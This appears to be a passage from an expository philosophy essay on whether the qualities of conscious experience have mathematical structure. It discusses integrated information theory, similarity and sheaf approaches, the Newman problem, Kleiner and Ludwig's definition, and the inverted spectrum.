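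The lemma better supports a method for comparing qualities. Tsuchiya and Saigo ask whether red at the centre of vision is the same quality as red at the edge. Nobody can describe either red well enough to answer directly, but a person can compare each with all her other colour experiences. If every comparison comes out the same, the two reds have the same place in the structure.

The result depends on which relations the researcher includes. In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses Rudolf Carnap's attempt to characterise experiences using only the similarity between them. Nelson Goodman's basic worry was that similarity alone cannot capture everything about experience. Chalmers thinks structuralists have other options even if Carnap's account fails.

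### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from a single experience instead of comparisons between experiences. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) argues that an experience feels the way it does because of its own parts and the relations between them. It identifies the quality of an experience with a structure of causes and effects in the brain that has the same form as the experience.

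To find this structure, one looks for the set of neurons, or other units, whose power to affect one another is least reducible to the powers of its parts. One then asks what the current state of each group of units within the set implies about the set's previous and next states. If the group's state implies something that the states of its parts do not imply separately, the group contributes a *distinction*, which consists of a cause and an effect. Distinctions are related when their causes or effects overlap. The distinctions and relations together form the *Φ-structure*. According to the theory, the amount of integrated information, Φ (phi), is the quantity of experience, and the form of the structure is its quality.

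Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, give a minimal example with two units, A and B, that swap states at every step. If A is on and B is off, A's state implies that B was on one step ago and will be on at the next step. B's state implies that A was off and will be off. If both units are off, Φ is still 1, but the causes and effects differ, so the quality should differ too. In the older version of the theory that Chalmers and McQueen use, describing the structure takes up to 27 numbers for two units and more than two million for ten, and nobody can calculate the structure for a human brain.

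Like Yoshimi, Tononi and his colleagues assign an experience to the state of a system at a moment. But they avoid Fekete and Edelman's objection about inactive neurons, because the structure they propose depends on how the units can affect one another as well as on which units are active.

### Why space feels extended

Grasso and colleagues began with space, time and objects because people can partly take these experiences apart by introspection. Someone looking at a blank page can attend to all of it, to its left half or to a small patch near the middle. Grasso and colleagues call each of these regions a *spot*, and argue that visual space feels extended because its spots have four properties. According to the theory, neurons linked to their neighbours in both directions would produce distinctions with the same properties. The table uses a single row of neurons, labelled A to G.

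| Property | What space would be like without it | Example in the row of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Spots would point away from themselves, as moments of time do | C, D and E together have their cause and effect among C, D and E |
| Inclusion | A spot would feel like a point or like the whole field | The spot B–F contains the spot C–E |
| Connection | Neighbouring spots would be at no definite distance from each other | C–E and D–F overlap in D–E |
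| Fusion | Space would feel fragmented | C–E and D–F together make up C–F |

A row of neurons gives a one-dimensional space, and a hexagonal grid like those in visual cortex gives a two-dimensional one. If the connections run in only one direction, neurons C, D and E might have their cause in D and E but their effect in C and D. Grasso and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why time feels as if it flows and space does not.

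This explanation is more detailed than a correlation between seeing and activity in visual cortex, because each feature of felt space has its own counterpart in the brain. But a critic can accept all these counterparts and still ask why overlapping causes and effects should feel spread out. Grasso and colleagues answer that the identity is a conjecture, and they judge it by how much it explains and whether its predictions succeed.

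One prediction is that damage to visual cortex should warp felt space around the blind area as well as remove part of the view. The INTREPID project, in which researchers with competing theories collaborate on tests, is examining this. Grasso and colleagues also predict that changing the connections between neurons can change felt distances even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. Success would show that felt space depends on connections, but not that the causal structure is the experience, because a relational theorist can also expect new connections to change how locations relate to one another.

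### Why redness is harder

When people introspect, they can compare red with other colours, but they find no parts within redness that could correspond to spots. Grasso and colleagues therefore propose to reason from the brain to the experience. They conjecture that each colour corresponds to a structure they call a *kernel*, which comes from a small group of tightly connected neurons. They describe this part of the theory as a proof of concept, and nobody yet knows what a kernel looks like. Redness may seem to have no parts because it has none, so the inference from space to colour is weak.

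Even if someone calculated a kernel, they would still have to translate it into a description of experience. Chalmers and McQueen note that the structure the theory assigns to a system is a mathematical object, and that it is not obvious how this determines a state of consciousness. In the example of the two swapping units, the theory gives a different structure for each state, but we cannot tell from the numbers what either state is like, or even whether it is more like seeing or hearing.

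To fill this gap, Chalmers and McQueen add the assumptions that each conscious state has a mathematical structure of the kind the theory describes, and that a law of nature links this structure to a physical state with the same structure. They think the theory is meant to include something like these claims, but call them "far from obviously correct". The four properties of spots provide part of a translation for space, but there is nothing comparable for colour.

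### Combining the two methods

Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, propose to use similarity judgements where introspection fails. For colour, their plan has four steps:

1. Collect people's judgements of how similar various hues are.
2. Identify the groups of neurons that support the experience of colour, and calculate the causal structures of those groups or of simplified models of them.
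3. Look for a way of aligning the causal structures that makes their similarities match the judged similarities of the hues. Some alignments may capture brightness or saturation instead.
4. Use the part of the structure that produces the match to infer the inner structure of redness.

The third step requires a measure of how similar two causal structures are, which the current version of the theory lacks. Hendren and colleagues suggest borrowing one from research on how similar colours appear to people.

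The fourth step is more difficult, because different inner structures can produce exactly the same similarities. Suppose that each colour has several components, and that the dissimilarity of two colours is the number of components that belong to only one of them. Here are two possibilities:

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *c*, *d* | *d*, *e*, *f* |
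| Second version | *z* | *z*, *a*, *b* | *z*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* |

In both versions, red and orange are 2 apart, orange and blue 4, and red and blue 6, but red has as many components as blue in the first version and only one component in the second. Similarity judgements could therefore rule out some inner structures but not determine which of the rest is correct. Hendren and colleagues accept a related limit. They hold that two experiences must have the same relations to be identical, but that having the same relations is not direct evidence that they are identical.

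A complicated causal structure also has many parts, so a search through them may find one that reproduces the similarities among the hues by accident. A fairer test would choose the part using some of the hues and then predict the similarities among the others.

If the plan worked, it would explain why the relations hold. Red would be more like orange than like blue because its causal structure is more like orange's. Hendren and colleagues think this would also answer the Newman problem, the objection that a mere pattern of relations is too easy to satisfy. A strict relationalist would reverse the explanation, saying that red is what it is because of these similarities.

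The two views also seem to disagree, as Clark and Rosenthal do, about someone who loses the ability to see some colours. On integrated information theory, her experience of red stays the same if its own causal structure does. But a relationalist could reach the same answer by defining red by its relations to all possible colours, including those she can no longer see.

### Joining parts of the visual field

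A quality usually occurs as part of a larger scene. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues object that the arrangement of a scene does not capture what it is like, because describing an object as a coloured shape leaves out what its colour looks like. A table of similarities between scenes also leaves out how each scene depends on its parts. They therefore propose giving each part of a scene its own table of similarities and connecting the tables using *sheaf theory*, the mathematics of combining local information into a whole.

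They describe a hypothetical experiment in which a person looks at the centre of a screen with a striped patch on each side. The tilt of each patch varies from trial to trial. The person judges how similar the trials look overall, then makes separate judgements for the left half, the right half and the vertical line where the halves meet. This gives four tables of dissimilarities between trials. In each table, a trial's row represents its quality, much like the lists of distances in the Yoneda argument.

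The next step is to work out what the row for the left half implies for the central line, and then do the same for the right half. If the results agree, one can join the two rows into a row for the whole field, and splitting that row should give back the original two. If this works for every region, the system is a *sheaf*, and the qualities of the parts completely determine the quality of the whole.

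To connect the tables, Lee-Youngzie and colleagues assume that two trials look at least as different when a person attends to one part as when she attends to the whole. They assume this because attention often makes differences look bigger. But the assumption needs an exception for pairs of trials that have the same patch on the left and different patches on the right. Such trials look different overall, but someone attending only to the left should see little or no difference.

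Joining can also fail, as it does with the Penrose tribar, a drawing of three bars that form a triangle. Each corner looks like an ordinary joint between two bars, but no ordinary solid object fits all three corners as people see them. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues accept that this is a failure in how people interpret the drawing. The experience itself need not fail, since someone can see the whole impossible triangle at once.

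Lee-Youngzie and colleagues use binocular rivalry as their example from experience itself. When the two eyes receive sufficiently different images, the person sees them alternately rather than in a stable combination. They suggest that such failures to combine may be a sign of disunity in consciousness. However, someone who sees first one image and then the other could have a unified experience each time. Rivalry is stronger evidence that the two images cannot both belong to one stable experience.

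A successful sheaf would explain how the qualities of a scene depend on those of its parts. But it would still describe the parts by their similarities, so it would not show whether redness has an inner structure.

### Is there a remainder?

Some philosophers think that a quality is more than its structure, whether relational or internal. Hendren and colleagues use William Seager's phrase "intrinsic residue" for what structural accounts seem to leave out. One argument for this residue is that relations need something to relate, just as a distance between villages requires the villages. Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington argued in the 1920s that physics describes only relations, not the inner nature of matter. Some philosophers have since suggested that consciousness is, or reveals, this inner nature. Another argument is that two people's experiences could apparently have the same structure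 even if one person's red were the other's green. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that someone who knew all the physical facts about colour vision would still learn something new on first seeing red.

Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, presents the dispute as a conflict between three claims:

- Natural science can analyse everything it studies in terms of structure.
- Consciousness is, or has, something more than structure.
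- Natural science can explain consciousness.

Each claim seems plausible, but they cannot all be true. Chalmers accepts the first two and concludes that the third is false. Loorits rejects the second and argues that qualities are entirely structural.

His account comes from the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who proposed that small groups of neurons represent each aspect of a conscious experience. When the group for red becomes active enough, the person sees red. The group also slightly excites many connected groups, which represent things the person associates with red through their own history or through evolution. These associations stay below the threshold for consciousness, but together they influence the parts of the brain that plan and report. On this account, the quality of red is the whole network of associations. It seems simple because the person can detect the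 network's combined effect but not its components.

Loorits illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A low note on a guitar seems to have a simple sound. After listening to its overtones separately, a person can hear them in the original note and begins to understand why it sounds the way it does. Loorits takes this to show that the quality had parts all along. But attending to the overtones may have created a new experience instead of revealing the structure of the old one. He replies that listeners still recognise the original sound and find it just as rich as before.

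A critic can also object that each overtone has its own quality, so the example explains some qualities by others. Loorits answers that the components had no qualities while they were unconscious, and that each acquired one only when it crossed the threshold of consciousness and excited its own network of associations. This avoids explaining a quality by others that are already conscious, but someone who thinks structure leaves part of a quality unexplained can still ask why activity above the threshold feels like anything.

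*Phenomenal Consciousness as a Structure in Our Brains* (Loorits, 2019) predicts that a device that stimulated the right neurons should bring some of the hidden components of red into consciousness, and that the person should recognise them as parts of the redness she already knew. Loorits accepts that a quality that could not be taken apart in this way would be evidence against his account. It would be hard to distinguish a component of a quality from something that merely accompanies it. If stimulation made someone think of strawberries whenever she saw red, the thought could be part of the redness or just something that redness brings to mind.

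Loorits's view also blurs the contrast between relations and inner structure. He describes the inner structure of red as connections between the neurons for red and those for other things. He says his general strategy would work equally well if the structure of a quality were its whole network of similarities to other qualities. But he also holds that nobody could ever become conscious of a quality's complete structure, so a defender of the remainder can always say that the hidden part is not structure.

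## When does a mathematical structure belong to experience itself?

The proposals so far give experience an order, a metric, a topology, a cone or a sheaf. Any of these could be a real feature of experience or just a convenient way to describe it. According to Kleiner and Ludwig, early authors mostly decided by intuition, and more recent ones rely, directly or indirectly, on a test with two conditions:

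- the elements of the structure are qualities or other aspects of experience;
- the axioms of the structure hold.

A metric on colours meets both conditions if its points stand for colour qualities, its numbers for degrees of similarity, and its distances satisfy the three rules for a metric. Stanley's topology meets them if its open sets satisfy the rules for a topology. Kleiner and Ludwig agree that a structure must meet both conditions to belong to experience, but they give three reasons to think this is not enough.

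### Why the usual test is too easy

The test allows incompatible structures. For example, the discrete topology on the six hues separates every hue from every other, while another topology separates only warm hues from cool ones. Both consist of the same six qualities and satisfy the axioms, so colour experience would have both, although no topology is both discrete and non-discrete. One can rank the same people by height and by age without conflict, but anyone who proposes a topology wants to know which hues are near each other in experience, and the test cannot settle that.

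The test also allows arbitrary redefinition. Suppose red and orange are 1 apart, orange and yellow 1, and red and yellow 2. If we give each colour a weight, say 5 for orange and 1 for the others, and multiply each distance by the sum of the two colours' weights, red and orange become 6 apart, orange and yellow 6, and red and yellow 4. These distances still obey all the rules for a metric, so they pass the test, even though they make red more like yellow than like orange. With other weights the triangle inequality would fail, but Kleiner and Ludwig point out that one could then drop it from the axioms and the distances would still pass.

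Their last objection is that the test needs almost no facts about experience. The two topologies passed without any observations of colour, and the same short argument would work for six smells or six pains.

### The Newman problem

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this difficulty in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that we can infer only the structure of the external world. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, applies Newman's objection to experience. The objection rests on the theorem that if a collection has as many members as a structure has elements, some structure on that collection is isomorphic to the original.

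The proof is short. Match the members of the collection one-to-one with the elements of the structure, and relate two members whenever the structure relates their partners. For example, take the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in their usual order, and match 1 with red, 2 with blue and 3 with orange. Copying "less than" gives the relation

*R* = {(red, blue), (red, orange), (blue, orange)}.

In mathematics, a relation between two things is just a set of ordered pairs. Red, orange and blue form nine ordered pairs, including pairs such as (red, red), so there are 2⁹ = 512 such relations among them. Six of these are strict orders that rank all three qualities, including *R*, which puts blue between red and orange. All 512 relations exist whatever the three qualities are like, so saying that some relation ranks them conveys only that there are three of them. Distances have the same problem, because one can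 assign any three numbers to the three pairs of colours in any arrangement.

Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, adds that the relation is as unspecified as the things it relates. If we know only that ">" orders some unspecified objects, it could mean "greater than", "older than" or "more jealous than".

Any set of the right size can have any relations, which is a serious problem for structuralists. If a quality consists only of its relations to other qualities, then a structuralist description of experience specifies only how many qualities it contains. The weaker view, that relations are all we can know about qualities, similarly implies that we can know only how many there are.

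Experiments on similarity avoid the Newman problem, because an experimenter who asks how alike two colours look has already specified the relation she means. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends structuralism as a method that is partly independent of any view about the nature of consciousness. The Newman problem is a good reason to separate the two, since it threatens structuralism as a view about consciousness much more than as a method.

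Kleiner argues that this problem also threatens theories of consciousness meant to cover animals or machines. With people, a theorist can use shared language to indicate which similarity she means. She cannot do this with a bat, and Kleiner thinks she cannot do it with a large language model either, because it does not use language as people do. In these cases she can only specify the structure abstractly. Integrated information theory, for example, assigns a Φ-structure to any system in a given state but does not specify which features of experience the parts of that structure describe. Chalmers calls the task of translating the Φ-structure into a description of experience the Rosetta Stone problem. Kleiner replies that if passing the usual test is all it means to have a structure, there is nothing to translate, because any experience with enough qualities has that structure. The Φ-structure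 would still contain a lot of information about causes and effects in the system, but the claim that the system's experience shares this structure would be empty.

### Restricting the relations

One way out is to count only some of the relations that exist. Russell answered that we are directly acquainted with certain relations in space and time, and Lyre applies this to the brain. The sense organs convert light, sound and chemicals into neural activity, which preserves changes and differences but not the nature of the original cause. Some relations also survive the conversion. If one flash comes before another, the response to the first can come before the response to the second, and "before" is the same relation in both cases.

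Kleiner points out that this answers a different question, about what a person's brain can represent of the outside world. The answer would be hard to extend to colour, because the similarity of red to orange is not obviously a relation in space or time.

Rudolf Carnap's proposed solution, which Chalmers endorses, is to count only natural relations. The philosopher David Lewis later proposed something similar. Looking alike is presumably natural, and *R*, which someone made up by matching colours with numbers, is not. Kleiner has three objections. Scientists may change their minds about which relations are natural. Identifying the natural ones may require a description that goes beyond structure. And the proposal assumes that experience contains relations in the mathematical sense, when mathematics may be only our way of describing it.

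The last objection seems the weakest, because a defender of Carnap need only say that the pairs in the mathematical relation are the pairs that really look alike. The second objection is the most damaging for a strict structuralist, who would have to admit that there is more to a relation than its pattern. Someone who only wants to describe experience can admit this without any problem for their view.

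Hendren and colleagues hold that integrated information theory avoids the problem because the relations between qualities depend on each quality's inner structure. But an inner structure also consists of parts and relations, so Newman's objection applies to it too. The theory's best defence is probably that its relations are causal, since defining a relation that pairs two neurons doesn't make one affect the other. This defence again restricts which relations count, and it gives stronger support for the claim that the structure belongs to the brain than for the claim that it belongs to experience.

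### Kleiner and Ludwig's definition

Kleiner and Ludwig instead require something in experience to correspond to each relation. Kleiner explains that this must meet strict conditions, because if any experience would do, the requirement would have nothing to do with the particular relation. Requiring the experience to involve the same number of qualities as the relation would help only a little, since very different relations can hold between two colours. The experience must also be present when the relation holds and absent when it doesn't.

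The definition uses four terms:

- An *aspect* is a quality or other feature of an experience. Some aspects involve others, as the similarity of two reds involves both reds.
- A *variation* is a change from one experience to another, together with a mapping that shows which aspects replace which. Some aspects may disappear and new ones may appear.
- A variation *preserves* a relation between certain aspects if the relation also holds between their replacements. Otherwise it breaks the relation.
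- A variation *changes* an aspect that involves others if that aspect does not apply to their replacements.

A mathematical structure belongs to experience if it meets two conditions. First, its elements are aspects of experience. Second, for each of its relations or functions, there is an aspect of experience that a variation changes if and only if the variation breaks that relation or function. Researchers could produce variations by altering a stimulus, asking people to imagine a change, or deriving possible changes from a theory.

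Because the condition covers every variation, the aspect must be present for all the combinations of qualities that the relation connects, and for no others. Two relations that connect different pairs therefore cannot share an aspect, which answers the objection about incompatible structures. An arbitrary redefinition also fails the condition unless experience contains an aspect that fits it.

The made-up order *R* no longer poses a problem either. It would belong to experience only if people experienced something about the ordered pairs (red, blue), (red, orange) and (blue, orange) that was absent when each pair was reversed, and there is no obvious candidate for what that would be.

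However, this solution depends on what counts as an aspect. If a theorist could define aspects as freely as relations, she could define one as "being one of the three pairs in *R*", and the Newman problem would return, so Kleiner has to insist that an aspect is part of what an experience is like. Chalmers holds that any solution to the Newman problem needs something beyond logic. Kleiner says his result challenges this, but his appeal to what experience is like also seems to go beyond logic. His solution is therefore closer to Carnap's than he suggests, though it says more clearly what makes a relation real.

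The definition gives some content to structural claims about the experiences of animals and machines. Under it, a theorist who says that a bat's experiences have a certain order is claiming that some aspect of them would disappear whenever that order broke. The definition does not provide a way to check this.

### Relative similarity

Kleiner and Ludwig first apply their definition to three colour chips. One chip is a fixed reference, say red, and the other two vary. Let *x* < *y* mean that *x* looks less like the reference than *y* does. If the other chips are blue and orange, then blue < orange, and the experience includes the aspect of blue looking less like red than orange does. The table shows how changing the chips affects the relation and the aspect.

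| Variation | Does the order still hold? | Does the first chip still look less like red than the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Green replaces blue, and yellow replaces orange | Yes | Yes |
| Blue and orange swap places | No | No |
| The blue chip disappears | No | No, there is nothing to compare |

The aspect changes exactly when the order breaks, so relative similarity passes. This is expected, because Kleiner and Ludwig define the order by how the chips look. The main assumption is that people experience relative similarity rather than just working it out when asked. The result also applies to only one reference colour at a time, and a different reference gives a different order. The structure is a strict order only if *x* looks less like red than *z* whenever *x* looks less like red than *y* and *y* looks less like red than *z*. Kleiner and Ludwig assume this but call it an empirical question.

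The example also reveals a mistake in Kleiner's later discussion. Kleiner and Ludwig had argued that incompatible structures always differ in their automorphisms, the rearrangements that preserve all relations. Kleiner later recognised that different relations can have the same automorphisms, because many have only the one that moves nothing. He replied that relations with only this automorphism could never belong to experience. But a ranking of finitely many colours by their similarity to red, with no ties, has only this automorphism and satisfies the definition. His proof relies on the stronger premise that no variation preserves the relation for even a single pair, and the first row of the table shows a variation that does. The mistake does not affect the definition, which tests particular pairs rather than rearrangements of all the colours.

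### Regions of the visual field

The second structure to pass is a topology, which does so because of an assumption about the unity of experience. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers proposed in 2003 that for any set of experiences a person has at one time, she also has an experience that includes them all. If she sees a red patch and hears a bell, there is something it is like to see the patch and hear the bell together. Kleiner and Ludwig treat this togetherness as a further aspect, one for each set of aspects that a person experiences as unified. A variation that moves an item out of such a set breaks the set, so its aspect of togetherness no longer applies.

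They cannot assume that every set has such an aspect. The patch and the bell would have one, then the patch, the bell and their togetherness would have another, and so on without end. They therefore limit the assumption to sets that people actually experience as unified, and take regions of the visual field as their main example. A region here is a set of positions in visual space. Regions form a topology if they obey the rules for closed sets, which are the complements of open sets:

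- the empty set and the whole visual field are regions;
- the overlap of any collection of regions is a region;
- any finite number of regions together make up a region.

Kleiner and Ludwig find these rules plausible and conclude that the topology belongs to experience. Their conclusion supports theories that start from parts of the visual field, such as the sheaf that Lee-Youngzie and colleagues propose.

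The third rule is the least convincing. It implies that the top left and bottom right corners of the visual field together form a region, but it is doubtful that people experience those two corners as a unit separate from everything between them. The rules may also count too many sets of positions as regions. Two regions can overlap at a single position, and by the second rule that position is a region. If every position is a region, the third rule makes every finite set of positions a region. A visual field with only finitely many positions would then have the discrete topology, which any set can have and which contains no information about which positions are near each other. The topology is informative only if the visual field has infinitely many positions, or if some positions are never regions by themselves.

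### Does experience contain distances?

In a 2023 preprint of their paper, Kleiner and Ludwig also applied the definition to metrics and concluded that a metric cannot belong to experience. One argument concerns the real numbers, which are part of any metric in the strict sense. Mathematicians usually construct a real number as a class of sequences of fractions, where the terms of each sequence get closer and closer together. Kleiner and Ludwig see nothing in experience that could correspond to such a class.

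This argument would exclude too much. Mathematicians also construct ordered pairs, usually as sets of sets, which nobody experiences either. Yet Kleiner and Ludwig accept that an order, which is a set of ordered pairs, belongs to experience. If a relation can belong to experience even though its mathematical construction does not, the construction of the real numbers should not matter either.

The preprint then tries whole numbers, and defines the distance between two qualities by counting steps in an order of similarity to some reference:

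- *d*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *x* and *y* are the same;
- *d*(*x*, *y*) is the number of steps on the shortest path through the order if one of them ranks below the other;
- *d*(*x*, *y*) = ∞ if neither ranks below the other.

Kleiner and Ludwig say that this distance satisfies all the rules for a metric, but it does not. Suppose that the reference is red, that orange and violet look equally similar to it, and that green looks less similar to it than either. Then green < orange and green < violet, but neither orange nor violet ranks below the other. The distances are

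*d*(green, orange) = 1
*d*(green, violet) = 1
*d*(orange, violet) = ∞.

The triangle inequality requires *d*(orange, violet) to be at most 1 + 1 = 2, so it fails. It fails in the same way whenever two unranked qualities have a third below both of them.

The distance also fails to count degrees of similarity unless the path may move only between neighbours in the order. Without that restriction, any two ranked qualities are 1 apart, because if *x* < *y* and *y* < *z*, then *x* < *z*, and the path can go straight from *x* to *z*.

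Allowing steps in both directions, but only between neighbours, repairs the definition. Orange and violet are then 2 apart, by way of green, and the rules for a metric hold as long as a path connects any two qualities. But this distance measures how much two colours differ in their similarity to red, not how similar they are to each other.

The version of the paper published in 2024 leaves out the section on metrics and its conclusion. It applies the definition only to relative similarity and topology, and mentions metrics only to illustrate the usual test and how the new definition improves on it. Kleiner's paper on the Newman problem uses a metric space of colours as its example of a quality space, with numbers that represent experienced degrees of similarity. But Kleiner also denies there that people experience phenomenal character as a metric space.

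Still, the preprint's main argument does not depend on the faulty distance. On Kleiner and Ludwig's definition, a numerical distance belongs to experience only if there is an aspect of two colours being a particular number apart, which disappears exactly when the number no longer fits. People experience colours as more or less alike, but not as 2 or 7 apart, so even a corrected distance would not belong to experience.

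### Numbers that represent an order

A metric could represent an experienced order of differences without anyone experiencing the numbers, just as a table can be 2 metres long, or about 6.6 feet, without either number being part of the table. Measurements of length represent physical relations, such as which of two tables is longer and how far they reach when placed end to end. The representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz and colleagues set out in 1971, specifies the conditions that relations among things must meet for numbers to represent them, and how much choice remains in assigning the numbers.

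Suppose that red and orange look the least different, orange and blue more different, and red and blue the most different. Here are two sets of distances that represent this order:

| | Red and orange | Orange and blue | Red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second version | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Red is closer to orange than to blue in both versions, and this corresponds to something people experience. But orange is twice as far from blue as from red only in the first version, so the order of the distances does not support that ratio.

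Measurement theory also weakens one example of arbitrary redefinition. Kleiner and Ludwig note that multiplying every distance by a constant gives infinitely many metrics, all of which pass the usual test. A measurement theorist would regard these as one structure in different units, like metres and feet. The weighted distances that brought red closer to yellow than to orange are a better example because they changed the order of the distances.

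However, some metric can always represent a consistent ranking of the differences between finitely many qualities, provided the difference between two qualities is the same in both directions. Each pair of distinct qualities can be given a distance between 1 and 2, with larger distances for larger differences. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because none can exceed the sum of two others. In such a case only the order belongs to experience, and the metric is a convenient way to record it, which is how Kleiner and Ludwig see metrics.

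Distances would represent more of experience if experience further limited which numbers could be assigned to them. With enough qualities in a flat space, the order of the differences can fix all the distances except for their overall scale, as the mathematics of ordinal scaling shows. People might also experience one difference as equal to two others combined, much as one table can be as long as two shorter ones placed end to end. Ratios of distances would then represent something in experience, even though the numbers themselves would not. For colour, the evidence of diminishing returns counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which the small differences along a route add up to the large difference between its ends.

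An order of differences could meet Kleiner and Ludwig's definition for the same reason that relative similarity does. The relation would be that *a* and *b* look more different than *c* and *d*, and the corresponding aspect would be the experience of that comparison. Comparisons with a colour in common, such as whether red looks more like orange or like blue, seem to be part of ordinary experience. It is less clear that anyone experiences red and turquoise as more different than yellow and violet before being asked to judge. If nobody does, the order that belongs to experience lacks some comparisons, and a metric adds them even though nobody has experienced them.

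## Why can one person's qualities not be matched directly with another's?

People have direct access only to their own qualities. A woman can compare the red of a tomato with the orange of a carrot because she experiences both, but to compare her red with a friend's she would need to have his experience too. Asking him doesn't help, because they both learned the word "red" from adults who pointed at tomatoes and fire engines, and each uses it for whatever quality those things produce. If tomatoes had always given him the quality that grass gives her, he would still call them red.

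In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2019) calls an aspect of experience *non-collatable* if no reasonable method can establish whether two people share it, and he defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects. Two people who look at a clear sky can check that they use the same word for its colour, that the same wavelengths reach their eyes, and perhaps even that similar groups of neurons are active. Kleiner argues that these checks do not by themselves show that the two people experience the same quality. So a hypothesis such as "this neural activity occurs whenever someone experiences green" is ambiguous, because light of 510 nanometres may produce different qualities in different people.

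### The inverted spectrum

John Locke described the problem in 1689. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, he was apparently the first to do so explicitly, though Nicolas Malebranche had come close. Locke supposed that violets produce the same idea in one man's mind as marigolds do in another's, and vice versa. Both men would still sort the flowers correctly and call violets blue and marigolds yellow. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body".

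Modern versions usually rotate the hue circle by half a turn, so red changes places with green, and blue with yellow. The common name, "spectrum inversion", is misleading, because flipping the spectrum end to end would exchange red with violet and leave green where it was.

Philosophers have used such cases against several theories of mind. If two people could behave in exactly the same way and still have different qualities, then qualities are more than behaviour. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, outputs and other mental states. Refuting functionalism requires a case in which the two people also have the same internal organisation.

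### Kleiner's relabelling argument

Kleiner's formal version starts from the fact that people can recognise qualities they have experienced before. Someone may find that artificial strawberry flavour tastes just like a real strawberry. She can therefore give each of her qualities a label, such as a word, a number or the press of a button, and use the same label whenever the quality returns. She can also tell other people how her qualities are related, for example which are alike, even if she cannot convey the qualities themselves.

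Kleiner's *experience space*, *E*, is a set of labels for qualities, together with the relations between those qualities. Everyone uses the same labels, but a label may stand for different qualities in different people. If two people agree about every relation, their labelings can differ only by an automorphism of *E*, which is a rearrangement of the labels that preserves all the relations.

Two labels *e* and *e*′ are equivalent if some automorphism takes one to the other. This sorts the labels into classes that do not overlap:

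[*e*] = { *g*(*e*) : *g* is an automorphism of *E* }

Mathematicians call the set of these classes the *quotient* of *E* by its automorphisms. Any claim about *e* that is meant to hold for everyone could just as well have used another label from [*e*]. So people can share a reference to the class, but not to one member rather than another.

### Counting the symmetries

In the square of four hues, red is opposite green and yellow is opposite blue. An automorphism can send red to any of the four corners. Yellow must then go to one of the two corners next to red's new corner, which fixes the positions of green and blue. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 automorphisms. Since red can go to any corner, all four hues belong to one class.

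Adding orange midway between red and yellow, 0.5 from each, leaves only two automorphisms. Orange is the only hue with two others 0.5 away, so every automorphism must leave it in place. Red can stay in place or swap with yellow, and if they swap, green and blue must swap too.

Suppose instead that orange lies on the same side of the square but is 0.4 from red and 0.6 from yellow. Exchanging red and yellow would now change these distances, so the only automorphism is the one that leaves every color in place.

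| Arrangement | Automorphisms | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Four hues on a square | 8 | {red, yellow, green, blue} |
| Orange midway between red and yellow | 2 | {orange}, {red, yellow}, {green, blue} |
| Orange closer to red | 1 | {red}, {orange}, {yellow}, {green}, {blue} |

People can share more than the classes of single labels show. On the plain square, nobody can single out red, but everyone can agree on whether two given hues are neighbours or opposites, because no automorphism turns neighbours into opposites. A full account of what relabelling leaves unchanged would also have to classify pairs and larger groups. For instance, the 16 ordered pairs on the square fall into three classes: a hue with itself, neighbours and opposites.

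In the last arrangement, someone whose red and yellow were swapped could be detected, because she would say that an orange looks more like a lemon than like a tomato, and everyone else would say the opposite. Experiments that align two people's colour similarities without using colour names depend on such irregularities.

But the count covers only rearrangements of one set of qualities. Suppose another person has five qualities that the first person has never had, with the same distances between them. Exactly one way of matching his qualities with hers then preserves the distances. It identifies which of his qualities has the place of red, but that quality still isn't red. So asymmetry lets us detect a reshuffling of the same qualities, but not their replacement by different qualities with the same relations.

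This limits what Kleiner's classes achieve. He argues that they describe what is accessible to more than one person, and that they may include some qualities that seemed private. When a class has only one member, people can refer without ambiguity to the quality in that place. But it is the same quality in everyone only if they all have the same set of qualities, and we cannot establish that from the relations.

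Kleiner also uses the symmetry to constrain theories of consciousness. A theory that links experiences to physical states should not depend on how anyone labels the experiences, just as general relativity does not depend on the choice of coordinates. He proves that such a theory must have a matching symmetry, but the theory's own laws help determine which changes of physical state accompany changes of label. Suppose a theory pairs the four hues on the square with four brain states. If the hues and the brain states both make a quarter turn, the theory stays the same. It cannot specify, in a way that everyone can check, which brain state goes with red, but it can specify which change of brain state takes a person from any hue to its neighbour.

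### How symmetrical is human colour experience?

Locke's exchange would probably be noticeable. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person whose hue circle was rotated by half a turn would judge the most vivid colours she calls "blue" to be lighter than those she calls "yellow". People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. She would see the hues between blue and red as hues between yellow and green, so she would fail to distinguish some purples that look different to everyone else.

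In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three exchanges that avoid the problem with vivid yellows:

- red with green;
- blue with yellow, and black with white;
- all three pairs at once.

The second exchange works because it reverses lightness as well as hue, so a light, vivid yellow becomes a dark, vivid blue. Palmer thought the success of these exchanges might depend on whether certain colour categories matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons for doubt. Dark yellow looks brown, which seems a different colour from yellow, but dark blue still looks blue. A pale bluish red looks pink, whereas a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. Reds seem warm and blues cool, though people may have learned these associations from fire and water.

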